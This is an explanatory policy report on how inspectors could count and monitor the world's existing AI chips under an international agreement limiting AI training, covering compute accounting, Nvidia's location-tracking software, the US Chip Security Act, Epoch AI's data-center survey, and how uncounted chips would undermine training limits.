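Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most AI chips quickly because most are in a few large facilities, though registering most clusters would take much longer. They are probably right, but the deadlines are short enough only for the smallest clusters in each size range. A cluster of 900 H100e could finish the run in 13 days, while authorities would have 100 days to register it. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem for clusters above 1,000 H100e by asking governments to start monitoring before the agreement takes effect.

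The agreement would require approval for any run above $10^{22}$ operations. Sixteen H100s, which their owner would not have to register, could complete a run of that size in about a week. Inspectors would have to find almost every AI chip in the world to enforce a registration threshold low enough to close this gap.

A register would lose much of its value if a country could withdraw and keep its chips. The draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice of withdrawal and, in that time, either remove its covered clusters from its territory or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, citing North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

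### Accounting for what counted chips do

If an agreement limits training, inspectors also need to know what the counted chips are doing. For this, the agreement draws on Scher and Thiergart and on 2025 reports by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues. In one method, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data center keeps a registry of its work and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors could check the registry by rerunning some of the declared work, ideally in a data center that both sides trust.

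On the earlier assumptions, a run of $10^{24}$ operations takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month, so its operator would have to account for more than 96 percent of them to rule out such a run. If the run could be spread over a year, the operator would have to account for more than 99.6 percent of the year's chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to show with most methods of classifying a chip's work, and they expect Baker and colleagues' research to help.

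### What owners can add to old chips

Existing chips don't have hardware designed for an international agreement, but inspectors and owners could add several kinds of monitoring.

| Measure | Existing chips? | Purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial-number checks, cameras and seals | Yes | Show that declared chips stay in place | Inspectors need access |
| Location software | Some models | Estimate where a chip is | Owners may not install it |
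| Slow outside connections | Yes, with minor modifications | Keep a group of chips out of larger training runs | Inspectors need access |
| An added secure processor | Yes, after development | Check a chip's location or work | Needs strong protection against tampering |
| Built-in locks that need several countries' approval | No, new chips only | Let other countries stop a chip from running | Old chips remain outside the system |

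Location software can measure how long a chip takes to respond to messages from servers in known places. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. Using several servers can narrow the area further. A slow response is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because ordinary network delays can also cause it.

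The test depends on knowing which chip answered, so each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist attack by a well-resourced government.

Scher and colleagues would use tracking software only as a supplement. Owners could refuse to install it, although manufacturers might persuade more of them by bundling it with essential security updates. The researchers expect this approach to work better against individuals and companies than against a state program.

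Limiting connections would not require trusting the chip itself. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips exchange during training. They think this is feasible with small changes to existing technology, provided inspectors can enter the site and monitor the equipment.

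A secure processor fitted beside an AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the device in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. An agreement that began before the device was ready would have to rely mainly on people and cameras.

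### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, is the largest known test of tracking for chips already sold. A customer installs a program that sends data about its GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs notes that the original version can't disable a chip. Jacobs thought it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part.

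Nvidia has since made the software harder to refuse. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in the region had to enroll to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

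The software covered just over 100,000 data-center GPUs at that point. Nvidia had already shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, so the software covered less than 1.5 percent of even that earlier total. The new requirement should raise the share, but it doesn't apply to every kind of owner. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software.

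Fleet Intelligence offers weaker checks for older chips. Nvidia says it supports Hopper (the H100's family), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin support attestation, a cryptographic check that a GPU is genuine and its configuration unaltered. The A100's family isn't on the list of supported chips. Inspectors who wanted a comparable check on A100s and H100s would therefore need other evidence, such as serial numbers they had read themselves.

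Nvidia also visits customers after delivery, but these visits cover only the chips at known sites. Huang said that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs in Megaspeed's deployments. That could be true even though Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia counted, because the others could have been elsewhere.

### The Chip Security Act

A US law may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would cost $12 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). By November, the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

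A proposed act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or inventorying advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed, agreed on December 3 to include it in the final defense package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Nvidia and other companies had earlier objected, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible.

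Congressman Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June, would do little to register existing chips. Its main requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already in a Malaysian data center would need no new mechanism unless it changed hands or moved. The amendment also exempts chips in the United States, which has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute.

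Huizenga's text allows methods that would work on old hardware. Periodic site audits count as a security mechanism, as do regular statements from a trusted operator that it can account for all of its chips. The Commerce Department could not use the act to demand a kill switch or physical changes to a chip for location tracking, but it could keep a record of the location and current user of exported chips. If officials applied that power to past exports too, they could start a partial register of American chips abroad. Eastland's sources said the three chip measures in the package, including this one, changed little before the final version.

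### A survey from outside

Researchers have already tried to locate much of the existing stock of AI chips without any power to inspect it. According to *AI data centers*, Epoch AI's survey covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026. By late November it covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of capacity for computing equipment.

Epoch AI's researchers find data centers through news reports, company statements and satellite images, then estimate each site's power from permits or from the size and number of its cooling units. At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Not all of their estimates are that close, and Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

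A site's power alone doesn't show how much computing it can do. The survey estimates that Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has 1.1 million H100e and 946 MW of power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing power from each megawatt because it uses more efficient chips. An inspector who knew only the Inner Mongolia site's power and assumed that it used the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate about 200,000 H100e.

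For most sites, Epoch AI infers the type of chip from estimates of what the owner had bought by then, allowing three months for installation. This is sensible when nobody can look inside, but the survey therefore can't fully check the sales records. If the records gave the wrong mix of chips for an owner, the survey would probably contain the same mistake. Inspectors who read serial numbers inside the buildings would have independent evidence.

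The November coverage estimate is also uncertain, at 45 percent with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. For a stock of 20 million H100e, that would leave 11 million outside the survey, with a range of 4.4 to 14 million. Most of this compute isn't secret, but Epoch AI mainly covers data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and it acknowledges that many sites under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. The survey is therefore weakest on the oldest chips and the smallest holdings, which would also be among the hardest for inspectors.

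It also has little coverage of China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its compute without better information, and expresses hope that officials have a credible secret estimate. Governments have sources that Epoch AI lacks, but a secret estimate won't help one country convince another.

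### How much could be missing

Suppose owners declare 20 million H100e and the sales records also add up to 20 million. If actual production could be 10 percent higher than recorded, up to 2 million H100e could still be missing. That is ten times the computing power needed to repeat the Grok 4 training run in 72 days, as in the earlier example.

A modest error in the records can be very large compared with the number of chips unaccounted for. In the example at the start of this section, inspectors had located 18.5 million H100e, accepted that 0.5 million no longer existed, and concluded that 1 million were missing from a recorded total of 20 million. If that total could be wrong by 10 percent in either direction, production could have been anywhere from 18 to 22 million. It must have been at least the 19 million that inspectors had already accounted for, so between zero and 3 million could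 be missing.

Better production records would help much more from some companies than from others. If the error were 3 percent for Nvidia, which supplied about 64 percent of the computing power, and 22 percent for everyone else, the overall error would be about 10 percent, and the other companies would account for four fifths of the missing compute. In that case, inspectors should focus mostly on records from Google, Amazon and Huawei.

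Manufacturers' internal records should be far more accurate than outside estimates, but other governments would have to believe them. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production of the Ascend 910C differ by about 350,000 chips, or 280,000 H100e. The United States might not believe Huawei about which estimate is right. China could likewise doubt Nvidia's records, especially if the US government had helped to prepare them. Each side could ask for shipping documents, factory logs and staff interviews, though checking those takes time.

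Inspectors couldn't tell from the total alone whether the missing 2 million H100e were in a secret stockpile. Some might never have existed, and the rest might be scattered among thousands of owners who each forgot to declare a few servers. The error also grows with the stock. On the earlier estimates of about 39 to 45 million H100e for September 2026, a 10 percent error would be about 4 million.

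Deep cuts make the same remainder more important. Suppose governments agree to remove 90 percent of a stock of 20 million H100e, leaving 2 million, but 5 percent of the original stock was never counted. If inspectors leave 2 million in declared facilities, the uncounted 1 million brings the true total to 3 million, half as much again as intended. In general, if the agreement keeps a share $k$ of the stock and inspectors missed a share $u$, the excess over the intended total is

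$$\frac{u}{k}$$

With the same 5 percent uncounted, the remaining stock exceeds the target by 10 percent if the agreement removes half of the stock and by 500 percent if it removes 99 percent. If inspectors in the first example instead removed 90 percent of the chips they knew about, 2.9 million would remain, which is slightly better but still far from the target.

One country might also hold all of the excess. If two countries with 10 million H100e each agreed to cut to 1 million each, and one kept an extra 5 percent of its original stock, it would have 1.5 million, 50 percent more than the other. Before the cut, a difference of 500,000 H100e would hardly have affected the balance between them.

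### Large holdings and small ones

Inspectors could probably count most of the world's computing power if the main governments cooperated. Five companies own about 71 percent of it, and they need accurate records to pay taxes, insure equipment and bill customers. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's survey together have computing power equivalent to about 4.4 million H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s needs roughly 14 MW, and Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be very useful for finding sites of that size or larger. They rate satellites as only somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, and for smaller clusters they would rely on sales records, inspections and people who know about the chips.

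Small holdings are much harder to count. Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 16 average American homes, excluding cooling, so power data would not reveal them. If 2 percent of a 20 million H100e stock were in clusters averaging 50 H100e, inspectors would have 8,000 clusters to visit. Many of the owners would be universities and small companies with nothing to hide, and most would presumably declare their chips if the process were simple and they could keep using them.

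Resale makes chips harder to count. Inspectors could follow invoices from the first buyer, unless a seller had closed or kept poor records. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace because someone has usually falsified some of the records. Scher and colleagues would look for them using informants, black-market investigations and undercover purchases. These methods can uncover individual smuggling networks but can't show that none remain.

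Buyers had little reason to falsify records made before anyone expected a worldwide limit, except those involving restricted exports. Negotiations would give some buyers a reason to do so. Governments could therefore make a later count easier by preserving sales records and asking for voluntary declarations now, even if they never agree on a ban.

### Which agreements could tolerate a remainder

Some limits, including a production ban, would work even with a poor count. An agreement to keep the world total within 10 percent of a target could work with 2 million H100e out of 20 million uncounted. A deal to publish rough national totals could also work, as long as neither country thought a gap of that size would give the other a decisive advantage.

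Training limits require much more accuracy. The next table assumes that one owner controls the entire remainder and can use it as a single cluster for a year, with the same chip speed and utilization as before.

| Aim | Remainder that would defeat it | Share of a 20 million H100e stock |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent another run the size of Grok 4's | 40,000 H100e | 0.2% |
| Prevent a run of $10^{24}$ operations | 32 H100e | 0.00016% |

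Assuming a single owner is pessimistic. A remainder of 40,000 H100e would pose little risk of a training run the size of Grok 4's if it were spread over 2,000 unrelated owners, but it would be enough for one if it were all in one government's secret facility. To rule out the larger run, inspectors could therefore concentrate on looking for big undeclared sites and big gaps in any one country's records. They would have a reasonable chance of success because a cluster of 40,000 H100s needs about 56 MW of power.

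No count of existing chips could be accurate enough to enforce the smaller limit on its own. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, protect whistleblowers and let inspectors interview researchers, who might know about a secret project even if its chips were missing from all records. These measures would be intrusive, and a government that objected to foreign inspectors in its data centers would probably object even more to interviews with its scientists.

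Controls on new chips would still keep any uncounted stock from growing while failures gradually shrank it. If 10 percent of chips were retired each year, an uncounted stock of 2 million H100e would fall to about 1.2 million after five years. If 200,000 H100e of new chips leaked out of the system each year, they would replace those losses and the stock would stay at 2 million.
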